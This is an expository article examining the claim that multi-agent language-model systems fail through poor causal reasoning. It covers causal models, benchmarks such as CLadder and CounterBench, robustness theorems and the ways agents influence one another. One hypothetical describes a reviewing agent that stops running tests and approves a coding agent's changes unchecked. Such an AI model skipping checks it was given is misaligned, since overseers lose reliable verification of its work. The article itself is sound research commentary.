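# Causal-reasoning failures in systems of several language-model agents

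## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, increasingly work as agents. A program runs the model in a loop in which the model plans a step, acts through tools and observes the result. A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents that exchange messages or act on the same files, budgets or markets. Such a system can fail even when each agent does its own job reasonably well. One explanation is that the agents reason poorly about cause and effect, so none of them predicts how its actions will affect the others' work.

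Suppose three agents handle a company's purchasing. A supplier states that a component passed a safety test that it actually failed, and a checking agent wrongly approves the statement. A summarising agent copies the statement into a briefing, a deciding agent reads the briefing, and the company orders ten thousand unsafe parts. Nothing the later two agents saw suggested that the statement was false.

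In *AI Agents vs. Agentic AI*, a literature review from May 2025, Sapkota, Roumeliotis and Karkee use a simpler version of this case, without the supplier, to illustrate a general claim. "Amplified Causality Challenges" comes first in their list of problems with multi-agent systems. They argue that language models learn correlations from their training data but cannot model causes. In a multi-agent system, "each agent's action can influence the decision space of others". An agent's decision space is the set of actions open to it at a given moment and the effects each would have. One agent's behaviour therefore changes the conditions under which another works. They call this inter-agent distributional shift, after the machine-learning term for a model meeting conditions unlike those of its training. In their account, agents that cannot reason causally do not anticipate these effects, so they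 get in each other's way or duplicate work. False outputs also spread and corrupt later decisions, which is called an error cascade. Sapkota and colleagues propose building causal inference and the modelling of interventions into such systems.

That is really four claims:

1. A single agent lacks a causal model, a description of which variables produce which others, from which one can compute the effect of a deliberate change.
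2. In a multi-agent system, one agent's action changes the decision space of the others.
3. The interaction magnifies the weakness that the single agent already had.
4. Causal modelling would repair the resulting failures of coordination.

These ideas need different tests, and any of them could be true while another is false. A researcher can test whether single agents lack causal models by running one agent alone. Agents in a multi-agent system change one another's options almost by definition, since a set of programs that couldn't affect each other wouldn't be called a multi-agent system. It is still an open question how much they do this, and by what route.

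It is harder to show that interaction magnifies the weakness in causal reasoning. Five agents working in sequence have more chances to fail than one agent does, even if each reasons as well as it did alone, so a lower success rate does not by itself show that interaction has made the weakness worse. Showing this would require running the same agents on the same task, alone and together, and finding that wrong predictions of effects account for the difference. Nor does a successful fix prove that poor causal reasoning was the problem. For example, a file lock stops two agents from overwriting each other's changes whether they misjudged the effects of their edits or did not know about each other.

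Sapkota and colleagues argue by example and report no experiment for the claim. On single agents, they cite earlier work and give examples of their own. They write that a model may learn that hospital visits go together with illness yet be unable to infer which causes which, and that a navigation agent that drives well in a city may misbehave in snow if it has no internal model of road traction. They say in absolute terms that language models "fundamentally lack the capacity for causal modeling", which measurements of single agents can test. As for the cure, they concede elsewhere in the review that working out causes from data on a large scale is an unsolved problem.

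Sapkota and colleagues cite one source for their account of amplification, and it supports only part of that account. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Hammond, Chan, Clifton and colleagues (2025), calls the actions and adaptations of other agents a key source of distributional shift and describes how information decays as it passes through a network of AI systems. In a small test, Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. The share of factual questions that the model could answer from the text fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. They compare this to the children's game of telephone, in which a whispered message changes as it is passed along, and they don't blame missing causal reasoning in either passage. Sapkota and colleagues add that link and support it only by argument.

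Another reason for caution is that their own list of problems gives two explanations for redundant computation and no test for telling them apart. They first blame it on missing causal reasoning, then later on poor orchestration. Directly after the causal claim, they also turn to communication and attribute failures to agents that lack a common understanding of the goal, ambiguous messages in ordinary language, and several agents trying to use the same resource at once.

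### Agents and what they share

A language model on its own only produces text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes how surrounding software turns the model into an agent. The software translates the model's text into actions, such as running a command or editing a file, then translates the outcome back into text for the model to read, and the loop repeats. For practical purposes, the agent's information about its surroundings is therefore limited to that text. If another agent changes a file, the first agent has no information about the change until it reads the file again.

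Reid and colleagues count agents as a system when they can affect what each other does or knows. Agents can do this through messages, structured calls from one program to another, or a shared folder that they read and write. Ten copies of the same agent count as ten agents, because each has its own text to work from. The agents' shared environment consists of the files, budgets, queues, servers or markets that more than one of them can change. Agents can influence each other through this environment without exchanging messages. For example, an agent that spends the last of a budget leaves fewer options for every other agent that draws on it.

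Many systems also have an orchestrator, which is an agent or an ordinary program that divides the work among other agents and checks or combines their results. Sapkota and colleagues expect orchestrators to assign roles, track dependencies between tasks, and settle conflicts.

Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of companies, including insurers, online marketplaces and start-ups, and found that in mid-2026 few of them deliberately build systems of connected agents. The two exceptions they name are commercial coding tools, which start several worker agents in parallel under an orchestrator, and office agents that serve different people and encounter each other in the same documents, calendars or codebases. Customer-service systems often pass a query from one agent to another, but usually only one agent is active at a time and it receives the whole original context, which leaves little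 room for misunderstanding. In the purchasing case above, by contrast, the deciding agent receives only a briefing.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

The usual formal tool for talking about causes is the structural causal model, which goes back to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It consists of the variables to be explained, outside influences (the noise) with a probability distribution, and a function for each explained variable that computes its value from its causes and the noise. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) illustrates the model with a clinic that offers two treatments for a chronic disease.

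The explained variables are the treatment X, which is 0 or 1, and recovery Y, which is 1 if the patient recovers. The noise is a single number U, which stands for the patient's age and spreads evenly between 0 and 1. The functions are:

X = 1 if U < 0.8, otherwise 0

Y = 1 if U < 0.4 − 0.1·X, otherwise 0

In words, doctors give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients and treatment 1 to everyone else. Younger patients recover, and treatment 1 does slight harm, because it lowers the age up to which a patient recovers. (Park and Lee leave the size of the harm open; 0.1 is one of the values they allow.)

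Treatment 1 looks far better than treatment 0 to someone who sees only the clinic's records of treatments and recoveries. Nobody on treatment 0 recovers, because all of those patients are too old. The patients on treatment 1 all have U below 0.8, and those with U below 0.3 recover, which is 37.5% of them.

The intervention do(X = 0) replaces the doctors' rule by setting X to 0 for every patient, and leaves the ages and the recovery function unchanged. Under this intervention 40% of patients recover, compared with 30% under do(X = 1). The ranking is the reverse of the one seen under the doctors' rule, because age affected both which treatment patients received and whether they recovered, and the intervention removes its effect on treatment.

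More records would not have revealed this. A second clinic could assign treatment 1 by lottery to 80% of its patients, with treatment 1 curing 37.5% of those who take it and treatment 0 curing nobody. Its records of treatment and recovery would match the first clinic's exactly, but the right advice would be the opposite. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) gives the rule that knowledge about seeing cannot, in general, answer questions about doing on its own. Nor can knowledge about doing, in general, answer questions about imagining, the third kind.

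Imagining means asking a counterfactual question, about what would have happened in this same case had one thing been different. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) distinguishes counterfactual questions, which look back at an event that has already occurred, from questions about interventions, which typically look forward. Suppose a patient took treatment 1 and did not recover, and we want to know whether she would have recovered under treatment 0. *Deep Structural Causal Shape Models* (2022) lays out the method in three steps: infer the noise from what happened, make the change, and recompute. Since she took treatment 1, her U was below 0.8, and since she did not recover, it was at least 0.3. With X set to 0, she recovers if her U was below 0.4. That leaves the values from 0.3 to 0.4, a range of 0.1 out of a possible 0.5, so the chance is 20%. A trial of both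 treatments could not have supplied this figure by itself, because it yields only the two recovery rates and not whether the same people recover under both.

The purchasing case raises all three kinds of question. An approval from the checking agent is evidence that a statement is true if the agent approves true statements more often than false ones. Setting the approval does not affect whether the statement is true. If an orchestrator told the checking agent to approve everything, no more components would be safe, and the approvals would stop being evidence. The counterfactual question is whether the purchase order would still have gone out if the checking agent had rejected this statement. The answer depends on what the deciding agent does when a briefing does not mention safety.

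Here, an agent has a causal model of a system if it can correctly predict how the system would respond to its actions, even if it never writes down equations. It may have such a model of a database but not of a calendar. When several agents work together, each has more to predict because it must also anticipate how the others will respond.

### Three failures that look alike from outside

Two agents share a budget of 100 hours of computing time on a server. Agent A starts a job that needs 70 hours. Agent B then starts one that needs 50. The hours run out and neither job finishes. The trace, which is the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and results, may show only these events, and several explanations fit them.

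B may not have known about A's job, either because nothing in its text mentioned the job or because B had read the status page a minute before A began. B's causal model could still be flawless, because 50 hours out of 100 was a safe request given the information it had. B needed a message about the job or a more recent look at the status page.

Perhaps B did know about A's job but mispredicted how the server would handle a second one. B expected the server to delay the second job until there was room, but this server starts every job immediately and stops them all when the hours run out. Telling B more about A's job would not have helped. Sapkota and colleagues have this kind of failure in mind, and it is the kind that a better causal model would directly fix.

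B may also have predicted correctly that both jobs would fail and started its own anyway. An agent might do so because its instructions put starting by noon above everything else, or because it noted the conflict while planning and then ignored it in the next step. "Badly" here means badly for joint success, a result that satisfies every agent's requirements, so B may have acted badly in this sense while doing exactly what its user asked.

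An experimenter can distinguish these by intervening on B. The first step is to state A's job plainly in B's text and run the case again. If B now holds back, it had lacked information. If it still goes ahead, the experimenter runs the case once more and asks B, before it acts, what will happen to the two jobs. A wrong answer suggests that B mispredicts the outcome, while a right answer followed by the same launch suggests that the problem lies in how B chooses its action. The procedure is imperfect because asking for a prediction may draw B's attention to something it would otherwise have missed, and the prediction a language model writes may not be what drove its action.

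A defender of the 2025 claim could reply that ignorance often results from a failure of causal reasoning. An agent that understood shared servers would expect other agents to start jobs that affect its own, and would check before launching. This reply has some merit where a check was available and easy. But if no check existed, or if A began between B's check and B's launch, even a perfect reasoner could lose the hours.

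The example that Sapkota and colleagues chose does not fit their claim well. The summarising and deciding agents did not know that the component had failed its test. A better causal model might have led the deciding agent to ask how often the checking agent makes mistakes, and to seek confirmation from a second source before so large an order, but it would not have shown either agent that this particular approval was mistaken. The checking agent may simply have misread a test report.

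## How well single language-model agents reason about cause and effect

The first part of the 2025 claim is that a single agent lacks a causal model. The best-known benchmarks relevant to this test the language model by itself, with written questions and no tools. They don't test whether an agent can make up for bad reasoning by trying an action and looking at the result, or whether it ignores its own good reasoning when it acts.

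### Two tests from 2023

A language model can know that hot stoves cause burns simply because people often write about it. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, wanted to test reasoning without such knowledge. Their benchmark, Corr2Cause, uses letters in place of familiar things and tells the model only how they correlate. A short question in its format would be:

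Suppose a closed system has three variables, A, B and C. A and B each correlate with C but are independent of each other. Does it follow that A directly causes C?

Suppose A, B and C form a closed system, meaning that no hidden variable affects them. If A and B each correlate with C but not with each other, then A causes C. This is because A and B must each have a direct link with C, and if C caused either of them, A and B would correlate with each other. Now suppose that A and B do correlate, but become independent once C is taken into account. Then A might cause C and C cause B, the influence might run the other way, or C might cause both. In this case, it doesn't follow that A causes C.

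The full Corr2Cause benchmark has more than 200,000 questions, with up to six variables. Jin and colleagues tested 17 models, including several versions of GPT-3, and found that they performed close to random guessing. Further training on Corr2Cause questions raised the scores, but the trained models failed again when the researchers renamed the variables or reworded the sentences.

CLadder, another benchmark from 2023, adds numbers to its questions. According to *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), each item starts from a causal graph, which is a diagram of which variables affect which, and a query about seeing, doing or imagining. A program computes the yes-or-no answer, and a template turns the item into ordinary language. A typical question (the numbers here are invented) describes the graph, states that 40% of patients recover without a drug and 55% with it, and asks whether taking the drug will increase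 the chance of recovery. According to *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026), models of the time did slightly better than chance. CLadder's creators concluded that language models might still be far from reasoning reliably about causes.

### What the higher scores are worth

Clarke and colleagues tested models released over several years on 9,866 new questions from the CLadder generator. Scores rose steadily, and current reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, regularly get more than 90% right. If CLadder measured causal reasoning as intended, most of the gap would have closed in three years.

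Clarke and colleagues argue that it doesn't. In the drug question above, a model can ignore the graph, compare the two percentages and check whether the question contains "increase" or "decrease". This shortcut gives the right answer to nearly all CLadder questions of this type. But in the clinic described earlier, where doctors gave one treatment only to the oldest patients, a model using it would recommend the harmful treatment.

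Simple programs can learn the shortcuts too. A random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many small decision trees, reached 87% accuracy after training on surface features of the questions. Clarke and colleagues also trained four openly available language models whose earlier training data probably didn't include CLadder. The models initially answered between 52% and 64% of questions correctly, and all of them passed 80% after training on 2,000 answered questions and 94% after 16,000. The smallest improved about as fast as the largest, which would be unexpected if they were learning to reason. CLadder questions have circulated online since 2023, so newer commercial models may have learned the same patterns in training, but outsiders cannot check this without seeing the training data.

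The researchers then deleted parts of the questions. Without the causal graph and background conditions, the questions have no definite answer by formal causal reasoning, yet the scores of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Deleting some or all of the probabilities lowered scores more, but the models still scored 11 to 21 percentage points above chance.

Clarke and colleagues take this as evidence that the models are probably not reasoning causally. It is better evidence that the test doesn't require causal reasoning. A competent statistician forced to answer yes or no without the graph would rely on the remaining percentages, and on CLadder would usually be right. This defence is weaker when the probabilities are removed too, because the statistician would have little except the wording to go on.

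Other results are harder to explain away. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly every time, but deleting "hard" from "hard-working" made it wrong almost every time. It answered a nearly identical question with different variable names correctly in only 8% of runs. On CounterBench, a set of counterfactual questions with abstract variable names, every leading model that Clarke and colleagues tried scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, where guessing gives 50%. The random forest, trained only on CLadder, scored 79.1%, so CounterBench evidently has exploitable patterns of its own, but a model that could reason formally about counterfactuals should not have needed them. Scores this close to chance from several strong models could also come from a problem in how the questions were asked or the answers were read, so it would help if another group repeated the result.

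There is some evidence of progress. Clarke and colleagues cite 2025 work in which Maasch and colleagues made causal problems progressively more complex and found that only one model, OpenAI's o1, did not get worse. This is consistent with reasoning models being better at causal reasoning than their predecessors, though we can't tell from CLadder by how much.

It is also unclear how much these puzzles matter to an agent at work. In the earlier example of two jobs on a shared server, agent B needed to know what the server does when the hours run out, which it might have read in a manual. It did not need to derive a causal graph from correlations. The questions in *METER* (2026) are closer to agent B's problem. The benchmark has 4,145 texts, each with three multiple-choice questions: one about what caused what, one about the effect of a new event and one about what would have happened otherwise.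 One medical question requires the model to infer that a procedure would clear a blocked vessel and so restore blood flow. Because all three questions concern the same text, a researcher can see whether a model that finds the causes also predicts the effect of changing them.

### Learning by intervening

*Better Think Thrice* (2026) attributes failures on counterfactual questions to the training data. It argues that models learn from questions about what actually happened, and so learn only the factual outcomes among all those a causal model would cover. This plausibly explains why models tend to fail on counterfactual questions, but it is too strong as a claim about what they can learn. People write down the results of experiments and argue about what would have happened if a general had taken a different route. Text written by people therefore contains a good deal about interventions and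 counterfactuals for a model to learn from, even if the model has carried out no experiments itself.

An agent with tools can carry out interventions. This helps in cases like that of the two clinics, whose identical records called for opposite advice. A model that sees only the records can at best report that they don't settle the question, while an agent that is allowed to assign treatments to a few patients can find out which advice is right. But this takes a different skill, because the agent has to notice that the records are inconclusive, choose a trial that would settle the question, and revise its beliefs afterwards.

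ADAM is a language-model agent that plays the building game Minecraft. *Causal MAS* (Bazgir, Habibdoust and colleagues, 2025), a survey of systems that use language models for causal questions, describes how ADAM works out which items each action requires. A language model first proposes causes from records of what each action consumed and produced. ADAM then tests these proposals in the game, for instance by removing an item and trying the action again. Step by step, it builds a causal graph of the game's technology. The language model's guesses can be poor as long as the experiments catch the mistakes.

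Minecraft is an easy place to experiment because its rules stay fixed and a failed experiment has few consequences. Agent B could have learned how its server treats a second job by launching one, but that would have used 100 hours of computing time. And on a shared server, B might not know whether its own job or someone else's produced the result.

Another design in the survey gives the agent an external causal model. Gkountouras and colleagues trained a separate program to simulate an environment. The language model proposes an action in words, and the simulator returns a description of what would happen next. The agent as a whole then has a causal model even if the language model has none. This is one reason to be wary of inferring the limits of agents directly from those of language models.

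### What robust behaviour implies

Researchers can study an agent's causal reasoning through its behaviour instead of asking it causal questions. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a theorem about this that applies to agents of any design. The agent in the theorem makes a decision to maximise a known score in an environment of several variables, some of which it may not see. Its regret is how far its average score falls below the best achievable average.

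Someone then changes the environment by fixing a variable, shifting its values, or doing either with some probability. The agent knows what changed but gets no practice under the new conditions. Richens and Everitt suppose that the agent keeps its regret below some bound δ under every such change to any variable. They also assume that the best decision depends on the environment, since otherwise an agent could do the same thing everywhere and learn nothing, and that the decision does not alter the parts of the environment that affect the score.

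One example is a doctor who sorts patients by risk and moves to a ward where everyone has received a certain treatment. To keep making good decisions without practice there, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases produce symptoms. An Alignment Forum post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, gives the intuition that an agent that achieves its goal despite disturbances must know how the immediate causes of its score work, how the causes of those causes work, and so on.

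The proof makes this exact by recovering the causal model from the agent's choices. The following example is adapted from *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (Ceriscioli and Mohan). An agent scores a point if it correctly guesses whether a variable A is 0 or 1. Another variable, B, affects A. The probability that A is 0 is 0.7 when B is 0 and 0.1 when B is 1. An observer doesn't know these probabilities and sees only the agent's guesses.

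The observer applies do(B = 0) with probability q, and otherwise do(A = 1). The agent knows q but not which of the two happened. Its chances of scoring are:

Guess 0: 0.7q

Guess 1: 0.3q + (1 − q) = 1 − 0.7q

The two are equal at q = 5/7. Below that value the best guess is 1, and above it the best guess is 0. An observer who sees a perfect agent switch at 5/7 can calculate that A is 0 with probability 1/(2 × 5/7) = 0.7 when B is set to 0. When do(B = 1) is mixed with do(A = 0) instead, the agent switches at 5/9, so A is 1 with probability 0.9 when B is set to 1. Since the probabilities for A differ between the two settings of B, the observer can conclude that B is a cause of A and calculate how strong its effect is.

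Richens and Everitt show that, in almost all environments, an observer can recover a causal model of everything that influences an agent's score. If the agent is perfect, the recovered model is exact. If the agent has some regret, the model is approximate and may miss weak causes, and its errors grow in proportion to the regret as long as the regret is small. Conversely, an agent with an approximately correct causal model can keep its regret low.

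The theorem implies that if an agent copes with every change in this large family, its behaviour contains a causal model of that particular environment. This does not prove that capable language models have causal models, because only experiments can show whether a given language model copes with those changes. GPT-5.2's trouble with "hard-working" is a reason for doubt. The theorem also does not imply that the agent could explain the causes in words or apply them to another environment. The observer extracts the causal model from a very large number of choices, and the agent may never represent it in a form that would help it answer a question on CounterBench.

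Richens and Everitt's theorem implies that an agent without a reasonable causal model of its environment must do badly under at least some of the changes the theorem covers. This gives some support to Sapkota and colleagues, who cite Richens and Everitt on this point.

The assumption that an agent's decision does not change its environment excludes most of what agents do. An agent that edits a shared file or spends from a shared budget changes the conditions that determine whether it succeeds. Richens and Everitt expected that one could drop the assumption, and Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) proved that one can in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. One example in their earlier workshop paper is an agent that runs a garden sprinkler. It gains points for wet grass and loses points for using water, so its decision affects the outcome it is scored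 on. Ceriscioli and Mohan also show that, under certain conditions, the choices of one robust agent are enough to recover the full causal model and work out the best policies for other agents in the same environment.

That last result is hard to apply to coordination between agents because it rests on demanding assumptions. The workshop version assumes that the observer already knows what all the variables are and which of them directly surround the agent's decision, and can ask for the agent's best policy under every possible mixture of changes. Nobody has such access to, for example, two office agents that share a calendar.

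### Is the limit fundamental?

Sapkota and colleagues say that language models "fundamentally" cannot model causes, and attribute this partly to research from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Their references only weakly support the word "fundamentally", and one of the three works they cite for the sentence is about judging whether text is factually consistent. Richens and Everitt, who do work at DeepMind, write that agents trained across many environments have an incentive to learn causal models. They leave open whether current training methods are enough, and do not claim that language models fundamentally cannot model causes. They add that no agent can learn a causal structure that its training data do not determine.

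A system trained to predict sequences can learn more than surface correlations, including something that behaves much like a causal model. Richens and Everitt describe a 2022 experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a GPT model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network developed an internal representation of the board. When the researchers altered that representation, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, even for positions unlike any in training. The experiment covers one network and one game with fixed rules, so it would be rash to infer that a chatbot has a similar model of a purchasing department.

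So "fundamentally" is too strong. The evidence better supports the weaker claim that current models reason about causes unreliably, that small changes in wording can reverse their answers, and that a high benchmark score is poor evidence that they will do well on a new kind of problem. This is still a concern for someone designing a system of agents, but it is more useful than the stronger claim because it suggests testing an agent's predictions about the particular server or calendar it will share with other agents.

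### Can interaction supply the missing competence?

Sapkota and colleagues expect interaction to make poor causal reasoning worse, but Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues at IBM Research argue in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) that interaction could improve it, because a whole system can have abilities that its parts lack. They start from much the same premise about the models themselves. In their view, language models hold correlations between prompts and responses, while a self-driving car has a model of what steering and braking will do, and a human can also imagine how things might have gone.

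Miehling and colleagues draw on neuroscience to explain how causal reasoning could arise in an agent. The agent predicts what its action will do, acts through a tool, compares the result with the prediction and corrects its model. Repeating this often enough should give it a model of causes, because it is changing things rather than just watching them. They report no experiment, call the process hypothetical for today's agents and write that such abilities are "not automatic".

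The argument is reasonable, but the interaction it relies on is mostly with the environment. One agent with tools and a memory could do everything it describes, much as ADAM does. Miehling and colleagues bring in other agents when they discuss a different ability, knowing how far to trust one's own judgement. Agents that share their confidence in a prediction could correct each other's overconfidence. But agents could also interfere with each other's learning. If an agent acts and another edits a file before the first checks the result, the first may learn something false about what its action does.

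Developers have built teams of agents to answer causal questions, and Bazgir and colleagues survey them. In MAC, agents first debate which statistical method to use on a dataset and run it to get a causal graph. Then one agent defends the proposed causes, a second attacks them and a third judges, using background information about what the variables mean. CFMAD assigns agents fixed answers to defend, including answers the model would not have chosen, and a critic questions each agent before a judge decides. LoCal, a fact-checking system, divides a complicated claim among several agents. One evaluator then checks the logic, and another assumes the opposite verdict and looks for conflicts.

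The sensible idea behind these designs is that a model which doesn't question its first answer may do better if forced to consider another. In one of the systems, CaCo-CoT, some agents reason and others check the causal consistency of their reasoning. Bazgir and colleagues report that it significantly improves results on tests of knowledge and reasoning. But such a team calls the language model many more times than a single agent answering once. To credit the improvement to interaction, one would have to compare the team with a single agent that gets the same number of calls and uses them to draft, criticize and revise its own answer.

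In *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024) divided each Corr2Cause question into fixed steps taken from the PC algorithm, a standard method for finding causes in data. The algorithm links every pair of variables, deletes the links between variables that are independent, and then works out which way the remaining links point. In the three-variable example above, it first deletes the link between A and B, and both remaining links must then point to C. The researchers gave a model the steps one at a time and included its earlier answers in each new prompt.

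All five models tested did better when they divided a problem into a series of calls than when they used the baseline prompts. The method also held up when the researchers renamed variables or reworded the questions, changes that had caused the specially trained models to fail in 2023. The comparison did not hold computation equal, since an ordinary prompt makes only one call. Still, a single model benefited from dividing the problem without a second agent. A team that debates causal questions would have to outperform this method with the same amount of computation before one could credit the team's performance to interaction between agents.

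## How one agent's action changes what another can do

The second part of the 2025 claim, that each agent's action can change the decision space of the others, is true almost by definition, but it doesn't specify what an agent would need to know to predict the change. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn from rewards, has a more exact description of such changes.

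### The world as one agent meets it

A Markov game describes how agents affect one another through a shared environment. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as a set of possible states of the environment, a set of actions for each agent, a number of steps, rewards for each agent, and a rule P for how the environment moves from one state to the next. All agents act at once in each step. P(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₘ) is the probability that the next state is s′ if the current state is s and the m agents take actions a₁ to aₘ. Each agent i chooses its actions using a policy πᵢ, where πᵢ(aᵢ | s) is the probability that it takes action aᵢ in state s.

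Agent i chooses its own action but not the actions of the others, which we can write together as a₋ᵢ. To work out where its action will lead, it must go through every combination of actions the others might take, weight each by its probability, and add up the results:

Pᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) × P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

The sum is over all combinations a₋ᵢ of the other agents' actions, and π₋ᵢ denotes their policies. The other agents choose at the same time as agent i, based only on the state, so the probabilities of their actions do not depend on aᵢ.

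P describes the environment's rules. Pᵢ describes how the environment behaves from agent i's point of view, which depends on both those rules and the other agents' policies. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that Pᵢ can therefore change whenever the other agents change their policies, even if P stays the same.

Suppose agents 1 and 2 share a server for testing software. When agent 1 runs its tests alone, they finish within the hour with probability 0.95. When agent 2 runs a job at the same time, the probability is only 0.4. Agent 2 runs a job in 10% of hours, so agent 1's chance of finishing is:

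0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.895

Then agent 2 gets a bigger project and runs jobs in 80% of hours:

0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.51

The server is unchanged and agent 1 behaves as before, but almost half of its test runs now time out. Sapkota and colleagues describe inter-agent distributional shift only in words. Using the formula, we can define it precisely as a change in Pᵢ that comes from the other agents' policies, π₋ᵢ, and not from P.

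The presence of other agents does not by itself cause a shift. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) notes that methods designed for a single agent are good enough if the other agents' policies stay fixed. Agent 1 could learn the figure of 0.895 from experience and rely on it for as long as agent 2's policy stayed the same, without knowing that agent 2 existed.

After the change, an agent that has learned only the figure 0.895 can't work out the new one. An agent that knows the two cases separately, 0.95 when it works alone and 0.4 when agent 2 is also working, can recalculate once it learns how busy agent 2 is. A causal model makes this recalculation possible, but agent 1 still has to learn the 80% from a message or the queue, or infer it from enough unfinished tests.

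Agent 1 cannot tell from the unfinished tests alone whether agent 2 or a slower server is responsible, because either would cause the same drop. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) separates these two causes of a changing environment, and adds that the shift caused by other agents is larger the less the agents know about each other's policies. Agent 1 could find out which cause is at work by running its tests when agent 2 is idle. If they finish 95% of the time, the server has not slowed down.

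In the reinforcement-learning literature, policies change mainly because the agents are learning. A language-model agent's underlying model usually stays fixed during a run, but the agent's behaviour can still change because it acts on the text it has read, not on the true state of the environment. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) defines such an agent's decision rule as a function from its history of actions and results to its next tool call. The agent may therefore act differently in the same server state if it has read something different. To another agent that sees only the server, this looks like a change of policy. A developer can also change a policy overnight by editing the agent's instructions or installing a new model.

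### Four routes of influence

The formula covers a single step. Over several steps, other agents also change the state agent i starts from and the text it relies on. It helps to distinguish four ways one agent can affect another, because they may need different remedies.

One agent can change which actions are open to another. If purchasing agent A buys a supplier's last 60 components, agent B can't buy them. A can also give B new options, for instance by opening an account with a new supplier. B will usually notice a lost option quickly, since a rejected order produces an error message.

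A change is harder to notice when it leaves an action available but alters its effect. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of changing shared data. A blind write sets a value regardless of what was there before, while a read-modify-write builds on the existing value. Suppose agents A and B both see that a warehouse is 60 components short. If each sets the order quantity to 60, the company orders 60, but if each adds an order for 60, it orders 120. An agent working alone gets 60 either way, so it would not learn the difference from that experience. Agents that edit the same code can have similar problems.

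The third way one agent can affect another is through information. Lyu and colleagues recorded a case on a live Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines with software that starts and manages their programs. A faulty update had left three services running a bad version. Agent A had to find and repair every affected service. Agent B had to prepare a canary for one of these services by copying whatever version the service was running. A canary is a trial copy, and this one would later take a small share of live traffic.

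A began by listing the services. B read the version at 4.5 seconds, while it was still the bad one, and created the canary from it at 6.1 seconds. At 8.2 seconds A repaired the three services on its list, which did not include the canary. Both agents reported success, but the canary was still on the bad version and ready to receive live traffic.

Lyu and colleagues compare this with what would have happened if the agents had worked one after the other. If A had gone first, B would have copied the repaired version. If B had gone first, A would have found the canary on its list and repaired it too. Neither order gives the actual result, so Lyu and colleagues blame the timing and write that neither agent made a reasoning error.

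This seems right about B, which had no sign that anything was wrong with the version it copied. It is less clearly right about A, which listed the new canary in its closing check but judged that it lay outside the incident. A had the information it needed by then, and if it had asked what the canary would do at the next release, it would probably have repaired it or at least reported it. So better causal reasoning could have helped even in this case, which Lyu and colleagues chose to show a pure problem of timing.

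Old information can also do harm when the agent that reads it writes nothing. In a test from *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026), one agent wrote a support ticket twice, and a second agent read the first version and passed the case on. The system missed the outdated read because it checked for such reads only when an agent wrote something.

Finally, one agent can change another's policy. Suppose a reviewing agent sees that a coding agent's last twenty changes passed every test, and notes that it can approve this agent's work without running the tests. The next faulty change will get through. Or suppose a supplier's sales agent learns that A pays any price on Fridays and starts charging more that day, so B has to pay more too. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns of a related problem in training, where an agent that has practised negotiating against too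 narrow a range of tactics may be badly overconfident when it meets new ones.

Information and policy are hard to separate for language-model agents because both reach the agent as text. The message "the balance is 40" is information, but "always ask A before ordering" works more like a new policy. One practical test is to give B the same situation and the same fresh readings before and after its contact with A. If B acts differently afterward, A has changed B's policy.

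An experimenter can do such tests on a recorded run. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) treats the run as a structural causal model and defines separate interventions that force an action, replace the result of a tool call, edit the agent's history, or swap the model from some step onward. The agent then makes all its later decisions again. Correcting what B has read and rerunning the case shows whether the influence came through information.

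An action often has its effect by several routes at once. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) divides an action's effect into a part that passes through the agents' later actions and a part that passes through the environment. In one of the paper's simulations, a clinician and an AI assistant treat a patient with sepsis, and the treatment fails. If the clinician had overruled the assistant at step 10 and given a different treatment, the chance of success would have been 82%.

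This effect can be split by keeping the original treatment at step 10 but letting the clinician and the assistant act afterwards as they would have after the other treatment. Their changed actions alone raise the chance of success from zero to about 37%. The other 45 percentage points come from the other treatment's effect on the patient's condition. A forecast that ignored how the clinician and the assistant would respond could have missed much of the benefit. The exact split depends on assumptions about hidden randomness, which observations alone can't confirm.

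### Intervening on an action or on a policy

So far we have treated the other agents' policies as fixed. But agents may choose their policies with each other in mind, so changing one agent's policy can lead the others to change theirs. Predicting these changes requires a model of how the agents choose.

A multi-agent influence diagram is a graph with three types of node. Chance nodes stand for things that no agent decides, such as demand for a product. Decision nodes stand for the agents' choices, and utility nodes for what each agent is trying to maximise. When an agent makes a decision, it knows the values of only those nodes with arrows into that decision node. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) explains that an ordinary causal graph doesn't distinguish between chance, decisions and utilities.

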